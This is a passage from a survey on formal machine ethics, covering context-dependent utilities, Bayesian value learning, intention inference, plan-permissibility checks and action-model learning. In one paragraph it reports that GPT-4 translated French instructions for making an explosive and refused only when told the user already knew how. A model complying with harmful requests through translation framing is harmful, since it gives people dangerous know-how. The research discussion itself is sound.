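Dennis's group had already acknowledged part of this problem. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) says that its language is too simple for robots in the home because it treats an outcome as equally bad whatever the circumstances. Juno, a response to that limitation, starts with a default model and a list of contexts. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night", and the changes to make to the model while that condition holds. In each cycle, Juno updates its beliefs, returns to the default model and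 applies the changes for every current context. HERA's rules then determine which actions are permissible.

In one example, having the lights off always has a utility of +1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility has a utility of −10 in the evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep. Turning off a lamp therefore totals −9 in the evening and +1 at night, so a utilitarian system turns it off only at night. Making utilities depend on context can also solve the problem of the inconvenient evacuation. In the Juno case study, leaving the house normally has a small negative utility, which becomes 0 if there is a fire.

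Contexts can change the values, the goals, who benefits or suffers from an event, and which background facts hold, but not the actions, the variables or the structural equations. So Juno can reconsider how bad it is to wake the residents, but it cannot learn that lights do not help in smoke.

There is a partial way round this, because equations can include background facts. In daylight, for example, turning on the lights no longer affects whether people can see. A modeller could add smoke in the same way:

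`canSee := (lightsOn or daylight) and not smoke`

A smoke detector could then supply the fact, and the link from lights to sight would switch off when it should, but only if the modeller had thought of smoke in advance. Juno therefore answers Nallur for contexts that somebody prepared and for new information that fits an existing variable. It does not help a robot in an environment where the causal links differ from those in the model.

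Later work from Dennis's group makes the models richer but no less laborious to build. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that earlier approaches assume the outcomes of actions are certain. Their system handles probabilities, sequences of actions and several moral theories at once. They test it on Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60 percent chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery. If he steals, there is a 60 percent chance that both live, a 15 percent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 percent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 percent chance that both die. With each death worth −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting both hours.

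Kolker and colleagues supplied all these possibilities, probabilities and values themselves. A model that can express uncertainty is more realistic, but somebody has to decide that the chance of Carla dying alone is 15 percent rather than 5. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), on the ethics of lying, keeps the simpler arrangement of a causal model with no loops and a single outcome for each decision.

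### Why people still write models by hand

The smart home's failure is also an argument for explicit models. Dennis and Fisher could trace the bad verdict to one number on one variable, and then discuss whether that number belonged there. If the home had learned its behaviour from thousands of examples, they might have discovered that it would not evacuate in a fire, but not why.

Explicit models also allow formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. Juno's developers used model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system. They let the checker vary which contexts held and in what order. They proved that whenever the smart home's agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. If a proof fails, the checker can return a counter-example, such as a fire at night, which shows users where a change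 to the model went wrong.

The paper reports this proof for the utilitarian and Kantian agents but not for double effect. Kant's principle did not produce the evacuation by itself, because it only rules actions out. On an evening when the children are quiet, it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights. The developers used the utilitarian rule to choose among the permitted actions.

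Another of the group's proofs concerned an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing. Its designers ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, to the aircraft and to property. The possible landing sites included an empty field, a field with people in it and a public road. The checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that the group's checker examines the code the agent will actually run. Developers could translate the properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can compare them with what they wanted.

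Such a proof is only as good as the description it starts from. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes this work as showing that an agent picks the most ethical plan according to a specified policy. If the model wrongly assumes that people can see through smoke, a checker can prove that the system always tries to evacuate them without revealing that nobody can find the door. Nallur and colleagues similarly warn that "ethical knowledge engineering", the work of describing a situation for the system, can introduce errors even when the reasoning is correct.

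Nallur and three co-authors on that paper nevertheless agree that most current systems making ethically significant decisions should use formal ethical reasoning. They also want testing, consultation with the people affected and monitoring after deployment. Dennis and Fisher also consider systems that learn their users' values over time. They suggest that if such a system stored what it learned as explicit rules, it could recheck itself against standard scenarios after each change and raise an alarm if its users' preferences seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics.

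## Cake or death: learning values and intentions when the causes are known

Lindner and colleagues took a first step towards learning in the same 2017 paper that presented HERA. A robot that is unsure what people value can start with several causal agency models instead of one. The models differ on what is good or bad, and the robot uses people's reactions to work out which is most likely to be right. Lindner and colleagues call the set of models, together with a probability for each, a doxastic causal agency model, from the Greek word for belief.

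### Four models and two observations

Their example is the "cake or death" problem, which they took from Stuart Armstrong. A robot can kill three people or bake them a cake, and it does not know which is right. The three deaths have a utility of either −3 or +3 and the cake has a utility of either −1 or +1, which makes four models. Each model starts with a probability of 0.25.

The robot then sees people praise or punish things. Lindner and colleagues assume that the likelihood of seeing praise for something is 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 otherwise, and that the likelihood of seeing punishment is 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 otherwise. After each observation, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every model. It multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the observation under that model, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

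Suppose somebody praises a cake. The two models in which cake is good go from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the other two go to 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The four numbers add up to 0.5, so rescaling doubles them to 0.40 and 0.10. Next, somebody punishes a killing. The model in which cake is good and death is bad goes from 0.40 to 0.32, and rescaling makes that 0.64. The table shows the probabilities of all four models, and what each principle permits in each model:

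| | Both bad | Only cake good | Only death good | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After punishment for a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Utilitarian principle permits | Baking | Baking | Killing | Killing |
| Double effect permits | Neither | Baking | Killing | Both |
| Pareto principle permits | Both | Baking | Killing | Both |

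To turn these probabilities into a moral judgment, the robot adds up the probabilities of the models in which a principle permits the action. Lindner and colleagues call this sum the belief in permissibility. After both observations, the belief that baking is permissible is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 for the utilitarian principle, 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 for double effect, and 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.96 for the Pareto principle. For killing, the values are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.36, in the same order.

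The utilitarian and double-effect beliefs about baking both reach 0.80, but for different reasons. Three deaths matter more than a cake in every model, so a utilitarian should bake exactly when deaths are bad. Praise for the cake therefore leaves the utilitarian belief at 0.50, however often it is repeated, and the belief rises to 0.80 only when somebody punishes a killing. Double effect judges each action by itself, so its belief rises to 0.80 after the praise and stays there after the punishment. The Pareto principle forbids baking only if cake is bad and deaths are good, and the probability of that falls from 0.25 to 0.10 after the praise and to 0.04 after the punishment.

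Lindner and colleagues noticed that their model therefore predicts that utilitarians will find praise for a cake less informative than other people do. They suggested testing this.

The method can handle conflicting evidence, but it gives all evidence equal weight. Later praise for a killing would exactly cancel the earlier punishment. Three punishments and no praise would make the robot just over 98 percent sure that deaths are bad. The robot starts out treating killing as equally likely to be good or bad. A designer could avoid this alarming starting point by choosing different initial probabilities, but then the designer would be supplying the moral knowledge.

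The robot learns only whether two numbers are positive or negative here. People still supply the sizes of those numbers, the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, the two actions, the intentions, and the causal links from baking to cake and from killing to death, which are the same in all four models. Somebody also has to decide what a reaction is about. In the cake example, the observation already includes this information. But if Mr. Smith's daughter found him exercising and told the robot "well done", she might be praising the exercise, his better health or, if she had overheard it, the lie.

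### If the causal links were uncertain too

The definition of a doxastic model doesn't require its members to share the same equations. A robot could therefore use a single doxastic model for both versions of Mr. Smith's case. In one, he exercises because he believes the lie, and in the other, because the lie itself motivates him. Suppose each version starts with a probability of 0.5.

The robot lies and Mr. Smith exercises. Both versions gave this outcome a probability of 1, so their own probabilities stay at 0.5. Praise and punishment would not distinguish the versions either, because their likelihoods depend only on moral values, which the two versions share. The versions predict different outcomes only on a day when Mr. Smith does not believe the story. If he stays in his armchair that day, the second version is wrong.

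Even then, the robot should not be too sure. HERA's equations have no exceptions, so an observation that contradicts a model reduces its probability to 0, and no later evidence can raise it. If Mr. Smith stayed in his chair because he had a cold, the robot would have ruled out a version that might be correct. The robot could instead assume that each version predicts his behaviour correctly nine times out of ten. One day in the armchair would then move the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. But somebody would have to choose that figure of nine out of ten, or the robot would have to estimate it from many more observations.

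This example also starts with a person's shortlist of two. Without a shortlist, the robot would have to consider every way of drawing arrows between the variables without creating a loop. OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* lists 25 such graphs for three variables, 543 for four, 29,281 for five and 3,781,503 for six.

Mr. Smith's case has five variables if we leave out `refrain`, which does not appear in any equation. HERA does not allow arrows into an action, which rules out many of the graphs. The four consequences can be connected in 543 ways, and `lie` can point directly to any selection of them, which gives 16 possibilities, so there are 543 × 16 = 8,688 possible graphs.

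Each graph also allows several sets of equations. A true-or-false variable with one cause can either copy it or do the opposite, and a variable with two causes can depend on both in ten different ways. The robot would need a likelihood for each observation under every combination of graph and equations. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016) similarly argue in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* that people must be using approximations when they learn causal models, because the computation required for exact Bayesian inference grows so quickly with the number of variables.

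### Working back from a choice to an intention

Intentions seem easier to learn, because people reveal something about their aims whenever they choose. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how an observer might infer them. The observer knows what each option would lead to, sees which one a person takes, and assumes the person chose sensibly given what they wanted.

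Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues represent the situation with an influence diagram, a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are choices the agent can make, state nodes describe the world, and utility nodes represent how much the agent values the results. In the trolley case with a side track, the switch determines which track the trolley takes, which determines who is hit and therefore who dies. Saving the five adds 5 to the agent's utility and the one death subtracts 1. Solving the diagram means finding the plan with the highest expected utility, which here is to throw the switch.

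To find the intention, they take the most favourable outcome the agent could foresee from this plan and check which parts of that outcome the plan depends on. They do this by removing some nodes and solving the diagram again. Without the nodes for the man on the side track, the agent would still throw the switch, so his death is a side effect. Without the nodes for the five, the agent would leave the switch alone, because throwing it carries a small penalty and no longer achieves anything. The agent therefore intended to save them. This test checks whether the agent would still have acted, whereas HERA's test for a harmful means checks whether the five would still have lived without the one man's death.

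An intention can also include later steps. In one of their cases, a trolley is heading for one person. A first switch diverts it towards five people, and a second can then send it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible on its own, but nobody dies if the agent throws both. That is the best plan, so the agent intends the second throw as well. A HERA model covers a single decision, so its author would have to treat the two throws as one action.

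So far the observer knows what the agent wants. For cases where it doesn't, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assign probabilities to different desires. In their main version, the agent has a 10 percent chance of wanting to kill as many people as possible. If it doesn't, there is a separate 5 percent chance for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead. There is also a 55 percent chance that the agent follows a norm of favouring loved ones, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers.

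A computer draws a set of desires at random, works out what an agent with those desires would do, and discards the draw if the real agent did something else. The remaining draws show which intentions are likely. If a man diverts a trolley from one stranger onto five, few benevolent agents would have done the same, so malicious desires make up a larger share of the remaining draws. If the person he saved was his brother, love for his brother could also explain the choice.

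Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the judgments of 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of 11 versions of the case, a man named Hank threw the switch, with one, two or five strangers or his brother on each track. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether Hank did it to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it to spare those on the main track. They also used a slider to say whether Hank valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

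In every version, people were more likely to say that Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill. They were most likely to suspect that he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sacrificed his brother. For permissibility, the model weighted the inferred intention at 0.8 and the number of lives saved or lost at 0.2. Its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.97. A simpler version, with three adjustable numbers for desires and norms instead of four, reached 0.95.

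That is a close fit, but the model had several adjustable numbers, and the experiment did not vary the causal structure. All 11 versions used the same two tracks, with different people on them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier research for the loop case, which has a different structure. The side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley will reach the five unless hitting the man stops it. People find throwing the switch less acceptable in this case. In the model, this is because the agent now intends to hit the man.

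A later experiment did vary the structure. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) started from causal graphs and had a language model turn them into 50 scenarios with 400 test items. They tested people on some of these items. When the harm was a necessary means instead of a side effect, both people and the language models GPT-4 and Claude-2 rated the action as less permissible and the harm as more intended. It made no clear difference whether the agent caused the harm by acting or let it happen. That distinction is important in HERA's models, where refraining can never cause harm.

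The small probabilities assigned to malice also have some support. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) argue that people presume an agent intended the good effects of an action and not the bad ones, unless something suggests otherwise. But Knobe found that disapproval makes people more likely to call a result intentional. A robot that copied people's judgments about intentions could acquire both tendencies.

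### Computing the robot's own intentions

To apply the principle of double effect, HERA needs the intentions of the agent, which is often the robot itself. The robot's utilities are already in the model, so it could compute the list of intentions that modellers now write by hand. It would not have to infer its own desires from behaviour.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in a way that suits this purpose, and also gives a measure of blame. The definition uses structural equations, as HERA does. In the simplest case, an agent who takes an action intends to affect a variable if some alternative would have been at least as good had the variable still taken the value the action gave it. The agent then had no reason to prefer the action to that alternative except its effect on the variable.

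We can apply this test to Mr. Smith's case, where lying has a utility of 4. If the robot refrains but an intervention makes `falseBelief` true anyway, Mr. Smith becomes motivated, exercises and gets healthy, and the total is again −1 + 5 = 4. Refraining is then as good as lying, so the robot intended the false belief. The same test shows that it intended his health. Condition 2 of double effect, which forbids intending anything bad, would then rule out the lie, even though the original modeller had left the false belief off the list.

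The result changes in the altered model, where motivation follows directly from the lie. If the robot refrains and an intervention makes `falseBelief` true, Mr. Smith stays in his chair and the total is −1 − 5 = −6. Refraining is much worse than lying, so the false belief is not intended and double effect permits the lie. When intentions are computed, the wrong arrow makes them wrong too, which removes the safeguard of listing the false belief by hand.

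The modeller also chooses the "reference set" of alternatives with which the definition compares the action, and this set need not include every option. In the smart home, turning on the lights and evacuating has a utility of 9. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the system intends people's safety but not the lights, since lights alone would not get anyone out. If the set also contains evacuating in the dark, the system intends the lights too, because an evacuation with the lights already on would be just as good. It intends safety in both cases, which fixes one fault in the printed model, but condition 4 still blocks the evacuation.

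Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner needed a more complicated definition for agents with several reasons. In their example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, so by the simple test he did not intend to kill Rufus or, by the same reasoning, Sibella. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway, and both deaths belong to that set.

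Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention does not solve the problem of closeness. They show that in the loop case, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the two events. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. They suggest using a single variable if the agent cannot imagine hitting him without killing him. Their definition also allows for uncertainty between several causal models, like HERA's doxastic models, but it takes the models and their probabilities as given.

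### Foreseen harm, and outcomes nobody could influence

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies both definitions to an example from the Law Commission for England and Wales. The owner of a plane plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone aboard will die. Under both definitions, the owner intends the payout but not the deaths, because the owner would have planted the bomb even if everyone had survived.

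English law can still treat this as murder, because the deaths were virtually certain and the owner knew it. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton's version covers any side effect whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, given either that the agent has acted or that its plan succeeds. The second condition matters if the bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, because the deaths are then unlikely overall but certain if the bomb explodes and the insurance pays.

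HERA could not simply use this broader definition in condition 2. The man on the side track is also certain to die if the bystander throws the switch, so double effect would forbid throwing it, which the principle is famous for permitting. With the narrower definition, the bomber's foreseen killings count only in condition 5, which weighs good against bad. Whether the principle forbids the bombing may then depend on the numbers the modeller assigns to the deaths and the insurance money.

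Ashton also objects that both definitions assume agents who maximise a known utility function. People are not always so rational, and an observer may not know what they value. The 2018 definition even needs utilities for situations that make little sense, such as an insurance payout without an explosion.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two further faults in the 2018 definition. They imagine an algorithm that shows people addictive videos to keep them watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm an even higher score, although it cannot put anyone to sleep. The second part of the 2018 definition says that agents intend only the best outcome they consider possible, so the algorithm would intend the user to fall asleep, which it cannot influence, and would not intend ordinary watching, which is the reason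 it chose the videos. Ward and colleagues' own definition counts only outcomes that the agent's decision affects.

They also offer a version that an observer can use without knowing the agent's utilities. The observer intervenes to guarantee an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the agent intended that outcome. They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin in front of it, it kept going right, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was.

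The test is less reliable when the intervention changes more than one thing. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. The added sentence probably made the danger more obvious, but a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

Compagno's *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) looks for intended effects in recorded data instead, but also begins with a causal model. All the other methods for learning intentions described here do too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave their observer the tracks and switches, and Ward and colleagues assume that the observer and the agent share a model of the environment.

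In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were going to grow anyway. The researchers prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that outcome to something the agent values. A robot whose model had no arrow from watering to growth would therefore never conclude that Alice wanted her plants to grow, however long it watched her.

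## Action plans: reusing the model a robot already plans with

Many robots already have a model of what their actions do, because they need one for planning. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. It relies on an action model, which states when each action is possible (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) used such a model to judge plans by ethical principles, without needing a separate hand-drawn causal graph. They published an extended version in 2020. Lindner and Nebel had also developed HERA before this work.

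They judge the plan as a whole because checking each step separately can give the wrong answer. For example, a utilitarian check on single steps would forbid a robot from waking a patient, even if the next step was to give the patient urgent medicine.

### A trolley with a timetable

In their version of the switch case, a state consists of four facts: whether the man on the side track is alive, whether the five are alive, where the tram is, and which way the lever points. The bystander can do nothing or `pull`, which moves the lever to the other side.

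The bystander does not control the tram, so the model also needs an outside event, called `advance`, which happens by itself at times 1 and 2. If the tram is at its starting point, `advance` moves it onto the track that the lever selects. If the tram is already on a track, `advance` kills anyone on that track. The effects of `pull` and `advance` are conditional, meaning they depend on the state in which each occurs.

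| Time | If the bystander pulls at time 0 | If the bystander does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lever points right, tram at start | Lever points right, tram at start |
| 1 | Lever points left, tram on left track | Lever points right, tram on right track |
| 2 | The one man dies | The five die |

HERA's model of this case needed a handwritten equation under which the man dies if the bystander throws the switch. Here, a program finds that link by running the planner's model forward twice, once with the switch thrown and once without. The planner's goal, that the five are alive, also replaces HERA's handwritten list of intentions.

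### Deleting actions and deleting effects

The do-no-harm principle forbids a plan if the robot could have avoided some harm by leaving out some of the plan's actions. For each bad fact that is true at the end of the plan, the program deletes actions, runs the rest and checks whether the fact is still true. The man dies if the bystander pulls the lever but lives if that action is deleted, so the principle forbids the plan. The principle always permits doing nothing, because there are no actions to delete.

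Deleting an early step often makes a later one impossible. For example, a robot that never picked up a cup cannot put it down. In these what-if runs, the program skips any action whose preconditions no longer hold.

It also has to try every combination of deletions. Suppose a robot lifts a shelf off a trapped man and then puts it back on him. If we delete both steps, he is still trapped, as he was at the start. Deleting just the second step is the only way to see that the robot could have left him free. The principle does permit a robot to trap someone and then release them, because it applies only to the final state. A modeller who objects can add a fact such as "has been trapped", which stays true once it becomes true.

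To apply the principle of double effect, the program tests whether a harm is a means to the goal. It deletes the harmful effect, keeps the rest of the action, and checks whether the plan still reaches the goal. In the switch case, as in HERA, the man's death is a side effect, and the principle permits pulling the switch.

In the footbridge model, pushing has a utility of −1 and its effect is that the man lies dead on the track. Without that effect, he is still on the bridge, the tram does not stop and the five die. The doctrine of double effect forbids the push because pushing is bad in itself and because the man's death is a means of saving the five.

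The second reason depends on how the modeller wrote the push. The definition deletes only the effects of the robot's own actions. In a more realistic model, the push would put the man on the track and the tram would kill him. His death would be an effect of the outside event, so the test would have nothing to delete. The principle would still forbid the push, but only because the modeller had given pushing a negative value.

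The last condition of double effect also changes. HERA added up the values of only what the action causes, whereas this program adds up the values of everything that is true at the end. If the model also included an unrelated accident that killed ten people, worth −10, the total after pulling the lever would fall from 4 to −6. Deaths that the bystander could not have prevented would then make the principle forbid saving the five.

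### How long the check takes

Lindner and colleagues also worked out how difficult it is to check a finished plan under each principle. One principle, based on Asimov's first law, forbids a plan if another plan would have avoided at least one of its harms. In both trolley cases, it forbids every plan, including doing nothing.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
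|---|---|---|---|
| No action bad in itself (deontology) | Permitted | Forbidden | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | Forbidden | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |

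The first check is quick because the program only looks up the value of each action. For the three co-NP-complete principles, one suitable deletion of steps is enough to prove that a plan is forbidden. To permit the plan, the program has to show that no such deletion exists, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Lindner and colleagues prove this hardness result for do-no-harm by turning a logic puzzle into a plan. Each step sets one of the puzzle's variables to true, so each choice of steps to delete tests a possible solution, and the harm disappears only if that solution is correct.

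The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are probably even harder, because they require comparing the plan with everything else the robot could have done, which is as hard as planning.

For a student project at Freiburg, *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) built a planner that looks for plans permitted by do-no-harm, and tested it on a version of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. In one puzzle, an ordinary planner took at most 0.003 seconds to find a five-step solution that killed a cat. The shortest solution that the moral planner found had 22 steps. Three of its five versions took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, and the other two did not finish within an hour.

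Benninger then added a train crash that the player could not prevent. Only two versions finished, taking 12 to 14 minutes. In the first puzzle, the good solution ended without any harm, so there was nothing to check. With the crash, every solution ended with a harm, and the planner had to confirm that no part of the plan was responsible for it. A plan with 22 steps has 4,194,304 possible selections of steps, but a plan with ten has 1,024, so short plans are manageable.

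A robot can therefore often reject a bad plan quickly, but may need much longer to approve a good one, especially where something has already gone wrong. If it runs out of time, it can fall back on doing nothing, which the do-no-harm principle always permits, but this is little help in an emergency such as a house fire.

### Quicker tests and overlapping causes

A later system avoids the search by using a simpler test. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) say that a plan causes a harm if the harm is true at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect, so the program needs to go through the plan only once. They wanted users to be able to ask why a robot chose one plan rather than another, and their user study suggests that the answers helped people understand the robot's principles.

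This works for the trolley because their model has no moving tram, and pulling the lever directly makes it true that one person will die. In the 2019 model, `pull` only moves the lever, so under the simpler test, pulling it would count as causing no harm.

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, object to trolley models that treat the deaths as part of the action, because such models make pulling a lever equivalent to shooting someone. They describe events and their effects in an action language, much as a planner does, but replace the but-for test with a definition based on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. This test counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

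In one of their examples, two factories run by automated agents, one making speakers and the other life-saving medicines, release waste into a lake at the same moment. Either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water. If each agent applied the do-no-harm test to its own plan, deleting its discharge would change nothing, because the other factory would still release its waste. The principle would therefore permit both plans, and the village would lose its drinking water. Sarmiento and colleagues count both discharges as causes. If the speaker factory had released its waste first, they would count only its discharge.

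The deletion test finds overlapping causes if they belong to one plan. An agent running both factories would try deleting both discharges and discover that the harm was avoidable. The test can miss the overlap when the other cause is somebody else's action.

Alan Winfield's rescue robot uses a simulator instead of a list of preconditions and effects. Its "consequence engine" models the world and the robot, including the robot's controller. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a later version ran every few seconds, predicted the planned action's result, and interrupted the controller if that result would break one of Asimov's laws. It then set new goals to reduce the harm, and the robot returned to its original task afterwards.

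A simulator can predict collisions that nobody listed as effects. But somebody has to build it, and Winfield's rules for minimising harm were also written by hand. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield describes the robot's ethics as consequentialist and calls it an "ethical zombie", partly because it cannot justify its decisions afterwards. To apply double effect, the engine would also have to simulate a world in which the push happens but the death does not, and a physical simulator has no obvious way to do that.

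### What the planner never needed to know

Using an action model saves people from writing a causal graph, but they still have to supply the moral values of actions and facts. They may also have to add facts to the model, because planning requires only the facts that affect whether actions are possible and goals are reached.

Benninger's Sokoban shows how much a planning model can leave out. The original game has walls, crates and marked squares. Benninger had to add a cat, the rule that a player or crate entering its square kills it, a railway track, the train's timetable and labels for the bad outcomes. A program could solve puzzles with the original model, but it could not have judged that a solution killed a cat. A warehouse robot's model might similarly include every shelf but omit a sleeping night guard.

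Somebody also has to write the action model, which Juba, Le and Stern call a notoriously hard task in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021). They propose that a robot learn the model from recordings of earlier plans, using their algorithm SAM ("safe action model").

### Learning to load a truck

A recording for SAM lists every action and the complete state before and after it. The algorithm starts with the most cautious assumption, that an action requires every possible condition and has no effects. It then applies three rules:

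1. If something was false before the action, it is not a precondition.
2. If something was false after the action, it is not an effect.
3. If something was false before the action and true after it, it is an effect.

In one of their examples, a truck and a package are both at location A, and someone loads the package onto the truck. Three facts could matter for loading: whether the truck is at the location, whether the package is at the location, and whether the package is on the truck. Loading might require each one to be true or to be false, so SAM starts with six candidate preconditions.

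Before the loading, the truck and the package were at A and the package was not on the truck. By the first rule, SAM removes the three candidates that contradict this. Afterwards, the package is on the truck and no longer at A, so these two changes become effects by the third rule. (The second rule has no work to do, because SAM started with no effects.) The learned action is this:

`load(package, truck, place)`

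`requires: truck at place, package at place, package not on truck`

`changes: package on truck, package not at place`

One example is enough here, and the result applies to any truck, package and place. SAM keeps the condition that the package is not already on the truck, which is not in the real model but is harmless in this case.

Juba and colleagues prove that the learned model is safe, meaning that any plan it allows will also work in reality and have the predicted result. However, the robot may fail to find a plan when one exists. For a small world with one truck and three actions, they calculate that 324 recordings are enough to be 95 percent confident that the robot will miss an existing plan in at most 5 percent of new problems of the same kind. In tests on twelve standard planning problems, SAM needed at most two recordings to learn the real model.

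The proof assumes that the recordings are complete and correct, that actions have certain and unconditional effects, and that nothing changes except through the recorded actions. The trolley case violates the last two assumptions. Between times 0 and 1, the lever and the tram move, so SAM would record both changes as effects of pulling the lever. Between times 1 and 2, the bystander waits and the man dies, so SAM would learn that waiting kills the man if the recording listed waiting as an action.

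*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) extends SAM to effects that occur only under certain conditions. Its example is a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. A safe model must not allow the treatment for these patients until the recordings establish how it affects them.

They prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the number of facts in a condition, so a person has to set a maximum number of facts per condition in advance. In a world with 20 facts, raising that maximum from one to two multiplies the main term of their estimate of the recordings needed by about 27. A few recordings were usually enough in their experiments, but the estimate matters for moral judgment because a serious harm may depend on a rare combination of circumstances.

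### Learning from less complete recordings

A robot watching people will rarely see the complete state. LOCM, an older family of algorithms, learns from the sequence of actions alone, but *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (2024) points out that it can fail even in simple cases. The paper presents SIFT, which also needs only the actions and comes with a guarantee. SIFT proposes hidden facts and checks whether they fit the sequences. For example, if every `move` names the cell the agent leaves and the cell it enters, SIFT can infer a fact that becomes true of the second cell and false of the first, which a person would call the agent's position.

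Such recordings contain more information than they seem to. An observer who records that somebody takes one block off another must also name the block underneath, which requires already knowing that it matters. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) addresses recordings that leave out some of these details, and notes that another recent method for incomplete recordings has no guarantees.

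Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) reduced the requirements further in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions*. In their example, an agent delivers packages on a grid. Their algorithm SIFT+ can learn the model from actions such as "move to this cell", "pick up this package" and "drop", without any information about states. A second algorithm, SYNTH+, can learn the model even if the recordings list only "right", "up", "pick up" and "drop". It then also needs data on where the agent is, how the cells are connected and which package is in the agent's cell, and each cell can hold at most one package. Both algorithms need sufficiently varied recordings, and someone or something still has to label each action correctly.

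Language models could take over other parts of the writing. In Zhong, Song and Pagnucco's *Principles2Plan* (2025), a person names general principles such as privacy, a language model proposes specific ethical rules for a planner, and the person then reviews and ranks the rules. A human expert still writes the action model. If a language model drafted the action model too, an obvious test would be to check whether the resulting plans work, but a draft that passed might still be unsuitable for moral judgment.

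### When working plans are not enough

Gösgens and colleagues treat two action models as equivalent if they accept and reject the same sequences of actions. This standard is sensible for planning, but a model that meets it can leave out the harm. If the cat's death never prevents the player from making a move, a Sokoban model without the cat accepts the same sequences as a model with it. SIFT also doesn't name the facts it discovers, so a person would have to recognise which of them stood for something bad before giving it a value.

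SAM has a different weakness. Its extra preconditions can distort the what-if runs. Suppose a robot has only seen people shut the front door while the garden gate was open. SAM would make an open gate a precondition for shutting the door. Now suppose the gate is shut and the door is open. The robot plans to open the gate for a courier and then shut the door to keep the house warm. Somebody has added an outside event to the model, in which the dog runs into the road if either the gate or the door is open.

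| Steps that remain | In reality | In the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Open gate, shut door | The dog runs out | The dog runs out |
| Open gate | The dog runs out | The dog runs out |
| Shut door | The dog stays in | The program skips the step and the dog runs out |
| None | The dog runs out | The dog runs out |

The do-no-harm principle forbids the plan in reality, because the robot could have kept the dog safe by shutting the door and leaving the gate alone. But the principle permits the plan under the learned model, in which the dog escapes no matter which actions the robot omits. SAM's guarantee still holds, because the plan works exactly as predicted.

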